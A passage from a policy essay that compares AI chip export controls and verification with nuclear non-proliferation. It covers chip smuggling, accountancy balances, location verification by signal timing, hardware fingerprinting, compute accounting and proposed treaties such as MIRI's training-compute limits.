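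*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) covers only inspection. Mauricio Baker, who later led the working paper on verifying AI agreements, studied how states had checked compliance with three kinds of nuclear agreement. He concluded that verifying an AI treaty need not be harder than what nuclear inspectors had already managed. This would require ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and a limited early system that governments could easily extend.

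Dario Amodei made the best-known version of the comparison at Davos in January 2026, when he said of Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026)). Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that he thought the United States was many years ahead of China in making chips. He compared chips with finished weapons, which is harder to defend than comparing them with uranium. But North Korea already has nuclear weapons and China already makes AI chips, so either sale would give a rival more of something it could make for itself, and probably a better version.

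Jensen Huang called the uranium comparison "a lousy analogy" when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put it to him in April 2026. Soon afterwards he told Stanford students that a billion people had Nvidia graphics chips and that he recommended them to his family but did not recommend atomic bombs to anybody, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. This is a fair answer to Amodei's wording, but it is a poor answer to the uranium comparison because most of those billion people presumably own gaming cards, which export rules largely leave alone. Nuclear rules make similar distinctions, and inspectors watch a few kilograms of highly enriched uranium far more closely than tonnes of ore.

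Several scholars also reject all or most of the comparison. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology with no ingredient that governments can withhold. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that chips, like fissile material, are a finite physical input, but think the differences matter more.

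| | Is AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons? | Are chips like fissile material? | Would nuclear-style controls work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Makes no such claim | Yes, in how states try to get them | Proposes a chip registry and inspections |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, potentially | Yes | Yes, against terrorists and small states |
| Baker | Leaves this open | Partly | Inspection could, with preparation |
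| Klyman and Piliero | It poses catastrophic risks | Yes, but models can be copied | Mostly not |
| AI Frontiers | No | No | No |
| Jensen Huang | No | No | Prefers talks between countries |

### Whether AI is as dangerous as the bomb

The United States dropped two nuclear weapons on Japan in August 1945, killing more than 100,000 people, so governments that later negotiated over nuclear weapons knew how destructive the weapons were. AI has caused no comparable disaster, so the claim that it could be as destructive is about future systems. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could help terrorists engineer a pathogen or shut down a country's infrastructure. They also fear that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, might find a rival's nuclear submarines or stop its missiles.

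AI Frontiers objects that a single nuclear weapon, even an old and crude one, immediately changes a country's position, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. It accepts that superintelligence might be an exception, if whoever built it first gained a lasting lead, but regards this as unproven. The objection seems right for present systems. No AI model gives its owner anything like the protection that a small arsenal gives North Korea, and the world's best model from three years ago gives its owner almost no advantage today.

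*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, warns that comparing AI with a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst dangers of the arms race. Amodei's comparison with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea has this problem. Nobody would sell North Korea even one bomb, but a government can reasonably ask whether selling China 10,000 H200 chips is worse than selling it 1,000.

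The deterrence proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* relies heavily on AI becoming this dangerous. During the Cold War, each superpower held back from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Hendrycks and colleagues think a similar standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is emerging in AI. If one state came close to building an AI that would let it dominate the rest, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would start with spying and hidden cyberattacks, and might eventually bomb the data centre.

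A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but a saboteur has to act before an AI project is finished, so they must know where it is and how far it has got. Dark compute would undermine deterrence by sabotage, because nobody can credibly threaten a cluster they have not found. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a large underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. This suggests that a single enormous cluster would be hard to protect, but it applies less to a project divided among several ordinary-looking buildings.

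### Few producers

Making bomb material and making AI chips are both long industrial processes that few organisations have mastered. If anything, chips are easier to control at the source, because TSMC dominates production of the most advanced ones and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Baker notes that uranium mines, enrichment equipment and nuclear plants are more widely spread.

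AI Frontiers seems mistaken when it says that nuclear technology depends on scarce minerals and that AI has no equivalent. Uranium ore is fairly common, and plutonium comes almost entirely from reactors. The hard part is either enriching uranium, which raises the share of U-235, the explosive form, from less than 1% to about 90%, or producing plutonium and extracting it from used fuel. Chips are similar, since sand is cheap but chip factories are hard to build.

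A better objection is that others will learn to make chips. "It's a chip that they can make themselves," Huang told Patel. He said China was already making millions of AI chips and had enough electricity to make up for their lower quality by running more of them. McGuire's forecasts for Huawei suggest that Huang was exaggerating. The objection also doesn't distinguish chips from enriched uranium, which Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all learned to make. Pakistan could build a bomb about a decade after starting its weapons programme.

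In both fields, therefore, supply controls mainly cause delay. AI Frontiers says this of export controls and argues that what matters is how a country uses the time. Delaying a nuclear programme by ten years was valuable in itself, because the government might fall or change its mind in that time. A delay in AI is less valuable if the country that is behind can use models its rivals have published.

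AI chips also differ from nuclear material in whom governments must restrain. States ran nearly all nuclear weapons programmes, but companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, according to a count that Klyman and Piliero cite. A company that wants chips for a shopping site has no military ambition to give up, so diplomats have little to negotiate over.

### Civilian and military use

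Nuclear technology and AI both have peaceful and destructive uses, but Klyman and Piliero argue that the likeness is superficial because nuclear technology has a clear line between the two. A power station can run on weakly enriched uranium and does not need the bomb-grade kind. The United States relies on this distinction in its energy agreements with nearly 50 countries, under which the partner gets fuel for ordinary reactors and agrees not to enrich uranium itself. AI has no such line, because a model that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

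Civilian and military nuclear technology overlap more than some comparisons with AI chips suggest. The centrifuges that produce reactor fuel can also produce bomb material, and by the time uranium is rich enough for a power station, well over half the work of making it bomb-grade is done. That is why Iran's supposedly civilian enrichment caused such alarm. Some countries also extract plutonium from used fuel for civilian purposes. Even so, an inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, and a reading of 60% needs an explanation, whereas no instrument can measure whether the work an H100 chip is doing is harmful.

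Chip designers could try to build in a dividing line. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest software inside the chip that would stop it from joining a large cluster, or from switching between inference and training, without permission. If the software withstood tampering, it could help prevent secret training runs, but it would do little to stop a criminal from running a finished model on one server.

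### Covert buying networks

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran the best-known nuclear smuggling network. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers home to Pakistan and used them to build its enrichment programme. From the late 1980s his network sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A factory in Malaysia made parts for Libya's centrifuges, though its managers apparently believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Associates in Dubai handled shipments. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship carrying some of these parts diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

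Much of this also appears in the alleged chip cases, including the brokers, the false descriptions and even the route through Malaysia. In 2023 CNAS estimated that a determined Chinese effort could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year, although its simulations allowed for hundreds of thousands. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 was 280,000. CNAS correctly expected smuggling to grow but underestimated how much.

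Khan, however, sold the means to produce nuclear material. Once a country had working centrifuges and knew how to build more, it could keep enriching uranium after his network had closed. Smuggled servers can't be used to make more servers, so the buyer has to keep finding new ones. A closer equivalent to Khan's trade would be smuggling ASML's chipmaking machines, along with engineers who could run them.

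The customers may also differ. Khan supplied governments that wanted weapons. If prosecutors are right, the larger chip networks that CNAS expected did develop, but many of their final buyers were probably ordinary companies, and the public evidence does not show that the Chinese state directs the networks.

### A minimum useful quantity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its inspections on a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for one bomb. PRCP (2024), a peace research centre in Prague, puts this at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of U-235. A bomb can contain somewhat less, as the Nagasaki bomb did with about 6 kilograms of plutonium, but the physics does not change from year to year. Inspectors can therefore decide how large a loss matters and look for losses of that size.

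The closest equivalent for chips to a "significant quantity" of nuclear material is CNAS's target of no more than tens or hundreds of chips smuggled a year. PRCP argues that a significant quantity of computing power "will always be a moving target" because algorithms keep improving, and the falling compute requirements described earlier support this.

A threshold for AI chips would not work like the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium, even if officials updated it every month. A tenth of that plutonium is not enough for a bomb, but someone with a tenth of a frontier cluster can still train a worse model, take longer to train the same one, or run copies of a model that someone else trained. A country with hundreds of nuclear weapons also gains little from another hundred. Klyman and Piliero say the advantages of AI do not level off in this way.

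Some supporters of the comparison accept that there is no threshold. Patel told Huang that any additional computing power was helpful, whatever the total. Hendrycks and colleagues liken computing power to fissile material, whose quantity influences a bomb's yield, and cite a correlation of more than 95% between training compute and test scores. That correlation covers models of very different sizes. But among recent models, methods can matter more than compute, as the earlier comparison of Kimi K2.5 with Grok 4 suggested.

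If every extra chip matters a little, it is hard to say where control should stop. Huang told Patel that the same reasoning would apply to memory chips and even electricity. Patel replied that the United States does restrict the equipment for making advanced memory. Enriching uranium also takes a lot of electricity, but no government has tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by restricting power stations in general. Officials chose to control the ingredients that were both necessary and hard to get. By that standard, AI chips are a sensible target for as long as they stay hard to make.

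### Counting, ageing and detection

Nvidia sells AI chips by the million, mostly to companies for ordinary commercial use. In 2023 CNAS estimated that there were about one million exported chips under American control, and it designed an inspection scheme that could cover 70 million. If one chip in a thousand disappeared from a stock of 10 million, 10,000 would be missing, which is the size of cluster that CNAS wanted inspectors to be able to rule out. An authority can therefore keep quite good records and still lose enough chips for a large training run.

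AI chips lose their usefulness much faster than plutonium, which helps the authority trying to control them. Plutonium takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, so material stolen in the 1990s could still be used in a bomb. CNAS estimated that about 5% of A100 chips would break down each year under heavy use, leaving fewer than four-fifths working after five years. It also found that the performance of AI chips for a given price doubled about every two years. A smuggler's customer therefore has to keep buying chips to keep up with the leaders, and each purchase gives the authority another chance to catch the seller.

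The ageing of chips is a weaker safeguard against a customer with modest aims, because better algorithms let old chips do more each year. Huang also pointed out to Patel that old chips are still usable where electricity is cheap.

Nuclear work leaves physical traces. According to Baker, centrifuges that make weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can detect at some distance from the machines. He sees no obvious equivalent for AI. But data centres use a lot of power and give off heat, and Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose looking for both. They think infrared satellite images could reveal a visually disguised data centre, and electricity records could give a rough idea of how much computing a site was doing.

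The same study lists ways to evade detection. An owner could build underground, pump the heat into a lake or the sea, or put the data centre inside a power plant. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore too confident when they say that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. Small sites are the hardest to find. The 27 servers in the Lui indictment would use roughly 300 kilowatts, about as much as a large supermarket. Heat from a building is also weaker evidence than particles of weapons-grade uranium, which strongly indicate that somebody has made the material. The heat shows only that something inside uses a lot of electricity, which could be a steelworks or a data centre running translation software.

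### Copies and uses

A second nuclear bomb needs as much fissile material as the first. Training an AI model takes a great many chips, but anyone who has the finished weights can easily copy them. Klyman and Piliero think this defeats most attempts at non-proliferation, because stopping the spread of a capable model is nearly impossible once its developer has released it.

Nuclear weapon designs are a partial parallel to model weights. Members of Khan's network kept electronic copies of some designs, which anyone could have duplicated. The designs were dangerous but useless without fissile material, so governments concentrated on the material. Weights are much more like the finished product, because the server or two needed to run them is far easier to get than a uranium enrichment plant.

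Hendrycks and colleagues would supplement chip controls with controls on model weights and on which requests commercial models fulfil. They propose an international ban on publishing models as capable as an expert virologist. They admit that companies probably cannot protect their weights from a superpower's spies, and would settle for keeping them from terrorists. Their plan therefore treats chips as one of several things to guard, whereas nuclear non-proliferation relied much more on controlling the material alone.

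A country can gain from having a bomb without ever using it, so the nuclear treaties mostly limit possession. Most of the harm from AI chips depends on how they are used. Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments should agree on rules for behaviour, citing Presidents Obama and Xi's 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking. AI Frontiers recommends standards bodies like those for aviation and medicines instead. These suggestions suit companies that operate in the open, but they are a weak answer to dark compute because somebody has to see how a chip is being used before they can object. The 2015 promise shows the problem, since American officials were accusing China of breaking it within about three years.

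### Why only nine countries have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them at the time, and nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed having them. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. This impressive record is the main reason to think that institutions might also limit the spread of AI chips.

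The institutions' share of the credit is less certain. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that so few states have nuclear weapons mainly because most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against the bomb. A determined country could often succeed. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who began Pakistan's programme, said his people would eat grass or leaves if they had to in order to get the bomb. Several countries that could have built weapons, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection instead, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes.

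This is probably the weakest point in the institutional comparison, because few governments have decided that they can do without AI chips. A country that gave up the bomb lost an expensive weapon it hoped never to use, but one that gave up chips would lose data centres, investment and software for hospitals and banks. Chip controls would therefore have to restrain nearly every country, whereas nuclear controls needed to restrain only a few determined ones.

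The treaties still helped governments that were undecided, since a country is more likely to renounce the bomb if its neighbours do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection of their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and other members promised to help them obtain it. The five countries that had already tested a weapon kept theirs but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. According to Baker, nonproliferation treaties now bind all but ten countries: the five recognised nuclear powers and five that have joined no such treaty.

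India did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, which used American heavy water. India had promised to use both for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful. In chip policy terms, this was diversion. In 1975, seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting as what later became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1978. Its members agreed to require inspections and to be careful about selling equipment for enrichment or for extracting plutonium. This kept buyers from shopping around for the seller with the weakest conditions.

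The Soviet Union supported nuclear non-proliferation because, like the United States, it did not want more nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for similar cooperation, with the United States urging China to guard its chips against terrorists. They point to the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States helped to secure Soviet nuclear and chemical weapons after 1991 out of self-interest. But American chip controls chiefly target China itself. Their closest Cold War precedent is CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. China has no more reason to help enforce chip controls than the Soviet Union had to help CoCom.

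### The programmes that escaped

The nuclear institutions also missed several secret programmes. Iraq had joined the treaty and admitted inspectors, yet it ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones they visited. The inspectors learned how close it had come to a bomb only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Libya and Syria also had secret projects while they were in the treaty, and Iran hid its enrichment work for years.

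The early nuclear inspection system was designed mainly to check the sites a country declared. Baker collects several explanations. Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find any secret sites, thought few countries could produce their own nuclear fuel, and doubted that governments would let inspectors go anywhere they liked. They also had no good way to find hidden plants. Chip controls began with some similar assumptions, including that few smugglers would operate on a large scale and that a licence or a seller's checks would reveal the real user.

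After Iraq, governments gave the IAEA wider powers to look for undeclared sites. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, and that the secret programmes the earlier system missed were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. His findings are encouraging, though the record would not include a programme that nobody discovered.

Detecting a violation is not enough to stop it. The IAEA established in the early 1990s that North Korea's nuclear declarations were false, long before the country's first nuclear test in 2006. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, and no other government was willing to accept the consequences of stopping it. BIS could face a similar problem if it proved that a Chinese company was using thousands of smuggled chips. It could punish the seller and put the buyer on the Entity List, but it could not seize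 the servers.

Baker draws a hopeful lesson from how slowly the nuclear inspection system grew. The first inspections covered only research reactors, then all declared nuclear sites, and eventually undeclared ones, and each stage made the next easier to accept. He recommends starting AI verification in the same way. But four decades passed between the founding of the IAEA in 1957 and the stronger inspection agreements of 1997, and the material needed for a bomb changed little in that time. Institutions for chips would have to learn from their failures while each generation of hardware lasted only a few years.

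### What chip policy offers in return

PRCP argues that an exclusive club of chip suppliers would not be enough without a wider political agreement like the "grand bargain" of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American policy already contains some parts of such an agreement, such as the licence exemptions for named recipients in the United Arab Emirates. In 2023 CNAS suggested that Washington could use trade agreements to reward South-East Asian countries for checking chip buyers, and could train their export officers.

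Most countries have so far received much less than this. Under the November rule, Washington asks Malaysia to help enforce American controls in return for a better chance of buying chips that Malaysia could previously buy freely. The nuclear bargain also involved withholding something and then offering it back, but the treaty made access to peaceful technology a right, and the suppliers accepted obligations of their own. A BIS licence gives no such right, and Washington can change its policy quickly, as it did with the Diffusion Rule.

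The leading AI countries have not offered to limit their own AI development. The nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised to work towards disarmament, and other members have complained for decades about how little they have done. A government that lets inspectors into its data centres would probably ask why American and Chinese laboratories should be free to train whatever they like.

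Safety technology might be easier to share. During the Cold War the Americans told the Soviet Union about coded locks that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without permission. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, as saying that AI needs an equivalent that each side would want its competitors to use. Nobody has built one. If someone did, Washington would lose little by sharing it, but other countries would still want the chips.

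Renting computing power may be the closest AI equivalent of a nuclear fuel contract. A supplier could guarantee a country a set amount of computing power in a data centre abroad, and in return the country could declare every large cluster on its own soil. Its companies would get much of the benefit of owning chips, and the supplier could cut off customers who broke the terms. But customers would have to trust the supplier not to read their data or switch off the machines during an unrelated dispute, and many governments would hesitate to do that while American chip rules change so often.

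## Can chips be accounted for as nuclear material is?

Chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium, because each is a separate object with an identifier in its silicon, so inspectors can count them exactly. But nobody has a reliable count of existing chips, and a chip in its recorded location may still be used for work that an agreement forbids.

The IAEA uses material accountancy, which compares recorded stocks and transfers with a physical count. Inspectors look for the loss of a significant quantity, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. They aim to find the loss while governments can still respond, which the IAEA calls timely detection. For material ready for use in a bomb, the goal is to detect a loss within about a month, because a prepared state would need only weeks to make the weapon. For low-enriched uranium, which needs more enrichment first, the goal is a year.

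At the end of each accounting period the operator measures everything on the site, inspectors check the measurements, and both sides work out the balance:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing count

At a plant that handles liquids or powders, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material is almost never zero, because some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. A plant that extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, without an obvious gap in its books. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has opened or moved a container.

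### The balance for a country's chips

Suppose a country starts the year with 100,000 H100e. It imports 40,000 more and exports 10,000, so its books show 130,000 at the end of the year, but inspectors find only 121,000:

100,000 + 40,000 − 10,000 − 121,000 = 9,000 H100e missing

Nine thousand chips is twelve times the roughly 750-chip level in the November 2026 rule. A group that ran them all together for 90 days at 40% of peak speed could complete about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4.

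Some of the gap would probably be innocent. At the 5% yearly failure rate that CNAS estimated for heavily used A100s, about 5,000 of the 100,000 chips would have broken during the year, and their owners may have thrown them away without telling anyone. The other 4,000 would still be far above the rule's level. An accounting system for chips would therefore have to record scrapped chips as carefully as sold ones, perhaps by making owners hand them over.

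An annual count would also be too slow. Someone who took the 9,000 chips just after the opening count could complete about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the next one. A monthly count would cut that to about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still more than twice the training compute of DeepSeek's updated R1.

Nvidia's count at Megaspeed is the closest thing to a real balance of this kind. It left roughly 50,000 processors unaccounted for, and investigators still have not explained the gap. Calculating a gap is quick, but explaining it requires someone with the legal power to enter warehouses and question the owner.

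### Factory records

The easiest place to start counting chips is the factory. As Cankaya explains, chipmakers commonly burn an identifier into each die before it leaves the factory, giving its production batch and its position on the silicon wafer. An inspector can read the identifier with inexpensive equipment through test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip. Changing it to a chosen value would require opening the package and reworking the silicon, which should leave traces that a laboratory could find.

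Cankaya infers from normal industry practice that TSMC very probably keeps a list of these identifiers. He worries that a dishonest employee could delete entries to help smugglers. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people on suspicion of stealing TSMC's manufacturing secrets, and investigators found that the suspects had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images on the company's screens.

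Cankaya therefore wants TSMC to publish a cryptographic commitment to its list. A mathematical function would turn the list into a short string of characters, and even a small change to the list would produce a different string. TSMC would publish only the string and update it with each batch of chips. Outsiders would learn nothing about its customers or output, but inspectors who later saw the list could check that nobody had altered it. The public logs of website security certificates use the same technique. Cankaya says it would cost practically nothing, and he wants TSMC to start now because a string published before a dispute is harder to dismiss as the result of political pressure.

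The commitment would prove that the list had not changed since publication, but not that it was complete to begin with. Cankaya thinks secret production in past years is far-fetched, because someone would have had to plan it before governments cared about AI chips. A more practical problem is that a factory record can list the wrong customer. TSMC's list presumably includes the nearly three million dies that ended up with Huawei, but under the name of whoever ordered them. The number of dies also differs from the number of working chips, because some dies fail during packaging and a B200 contains two. Chips from Chinese factories would need a separate record, which in practice only Beijing could require.

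### Registries and inspections

A registry would track each chip after it left the factory. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, describes a registry that would record each chip's identifier, its buyer, and the country or site where the buyer uses it. Cankaya cites a 2019 proposal by Zhang and Guin in which every company that handled a chip would sign for it digitally. If the chip disappeared, the last signature would show who had it. Signatures would not stop a buyer from lying about where the chip was going next, as the executives of Company-1 allegedly did.

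Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips, and install cameras to confirm that the chips stay there. This requires no new technology, but inspectors would need permission to enter.

Inspectors could test a sample of chips rather than all of them. Suppose the country in the example hid its loss with 9,000 replicas to bring the count to 130,000. An inspector who tested 42 chips chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one replica. If there were only 750 replicas, the inspector would need to test about 520 chips for the same chance. The test would have to read the identifier in the silicon or make the chip do a calculation, because a cheat can move labels, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. The owner also must not know in advance which chips or sites the inspector will choose.

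### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification would let an authority check on a chip without sending anyone. GPS works poorly inside data centres and is easy to fake; IAPS cites researchers who faked it with about $200 of equipment. IAPS instead recommends measuring how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its answer with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the signature shows which chip replied. The time the exchange took limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre, so:

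greatest possible distance = half the round-trip time × speed of the signal

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark if the signal travelled at the speed of light, or within about 1,000 kilometres if it went through fibre. The owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make the answer arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. The method is therefore better at showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country than at finding its exact position.

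Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply to a landmark in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds would rule out Shenzhen, but it would not show whether the chip was in Singapore or in Kuala Lumpur, 300 kilometres away. The test is harder to pass where borders are close. Seoul and Qingdao are about 600 kilometres apart, so a reply to a landmark in Seoul would have to arrive in under 4 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao.

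Many chips that are where their owners say they are would fail a strict test, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. In one IAPS example, data travelled 11,050 kilometres from Moscow to New York, cities about 7,500 kilometres apart. From some experiments with real connections, IAPS thinks more than half of the checks on nearby machines might fail if the authority assumed that data travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Assuming the speed in fibre would reduce the failures, but an owner with an unusually fast connection could then pass the test with a chip that is somewhere else. More landmarks close to data centres would help with both problems. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

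A chip without an internet connection cannot respond to a check. The authority would know only where it last responded and who owned it then, though even that would have been useful in the Lui case. If the charges are true, a weekly check would have shown within days that 216 chips were no longer responding from where they were supposed to be. BIS could have questioned the forwarder while the evidence was recent, and stopped the next shipment.

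### Fingerprinting

The timing check depends on a secret key. Someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract the key and use it to make another device answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by a hardware fingerprint, a pattern in its behaviour that comes from the physical chip rather than a stored secret. In small-scale tests, their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy.

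That is a promising start, but an error rate too low to show up in a small test could still produce thousands of errors among millions of chips. A practical system would also need fingerprints that stay stable as chips heat up and age, and that another machine cannot imitate.

A coarser method identifies the type of chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test in which the chip works through a large block of data in its own memory. The result depends partly on how that type of chip rounds numbers, so a different type would give the wrong answer or take a different amount of time. Will DePue used similar rounding differences to tell Nvidia's chips from AMD's. Such tests could detect a cheap gaming card passed off as an H100, but not one H100 swapped for another.

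### Chips already sold

All these methods work best on chips that have not yet left the factory. For chips that have already left, the opening stock in the balance is unknown. Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips in China is more than 140 times as wide as the 9,000 H100e missing in the example, so an inspector starting from those figures could not detect a loss of that size.

Location checks are also harder to add to older chips. Scher and Thiergart say that checks secure enough for a treaty would probably need new chips, or a second processor fitted beside each existing one. Someone holding a smuggled H100 has no reason to let anyone fit that processor. Records of chips that have left the factory are scattered among server makers, resellers and bankrupt cloud companies.

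Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. When South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, the IAEA had to work out from old operating records how much highly enriched uranium the country had produced. It had the government's cooperation and only a few sites to examine, advantages that an inspector looking for smuggled chips would lack.

Governments would therefore have to search for the chips. Satellite images and electricity data can help locate a large data centre, but they don't reliably reveal a small or well-disguised one. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as only a supplement to stronger methods. Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips through the supply chain, partly because so few companies make them and developers can now spread one training run over several sites.

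People who work at a hidden site may be a better source of information. If a site had 100 staff, and each independently had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it that year is about 87%. With ten staff, the chance is about 18%. A government could also lower the chance by choosing loyal staff and punishing anyone who talks.

The United States may soon pay for tips about smuggled chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of any fines resulting from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not dismiss staff for making one. A warehouse manager in Johor could become rich by reporting a large smuggling ring, but an engineer at a military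 laboratory in China would take a much greater risk for a reward that would be hard to collect.

### What the chips are running

Even with a perfect count, inspectors would not know what the chips were being used for. If the leading American laboratory secretly used a tenth of its lawful chips for a forbidden run, it would pass every test described so far.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a second kind of balance, which they call compute accounting. A data centre would keep a register of everything its chips did, and inspectors would check parts of it, in some cases by repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trusted. The owner would then have to show that too few chip-hours were left over for a violation.

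Inspectors would have little margin for error. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors could account for 95% of them, the remaining 1.1 million would be enough for about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly three times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to account for about 97% of the chip-hours. That could be difficult at an ordinary commercial site, because customers start and stop jobs all the time and do not want outsiders to see them.

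Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six layers of verification that could check where chips are and how their owners use them.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and buyers may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
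| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much computing took place, and trusted chips repeat some of the declared work | Inspectors need separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
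| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent and think a full version of any one could be enough. They expect that people could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three could start soon with little preparation, but a state that watched its staff closely could weaken all three at once. For the next few years, a treaty would probably depend on inspectors with physical access to the machines.

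### A treaty with numbers in it

The most detailed proposal for such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models, but all six in the earlier table took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so new training runs of that size would be banned.

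Nobody could keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of peak speed, they would pass 10²² FLOP in less than three weeks but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. The limit therefore fits the ban fairly well, although someone with 16 chips could easily train a model that requires approval without getting it.

These thresholds would make much smaller losses matter. The 216 chips in the Lui indictment would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four and a half months, and the 9,000 missing H100e would reach it in just over three days. Periodic counts could not catch that in time, and Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips, at least at first. The coalition would look for existing chips through compulsory reporting, supply-chain records, power monitoring, intelligence and short-notice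 inspections of suspected sites.

Better algorithms would gradually make the 10²⁴ limit too high. Scher and colleagues would let the members adjust it, and would also ban some research into more efficient training. That ban may be harder to enforce than the chip rules, since a researcher can work on an algorithm with a laptop and a few colleagues. They think the agreement would be technically sufficient if it began today, but concede that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it, that it would give up the American lead in AI, and that it would create some openings for authoritarian abuse. A reader who thinks extinction unlikely would probably not consider the agreement worth these drawbacks, though many of its methods for finding and counting chips could be used in a less drastic one.

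### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Congress is considering a far more modest measure, the Chip Security Act. Introduced in May 2025, it would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have some way to detect diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, it would also require manufacturers to share credible information about diverted chips.

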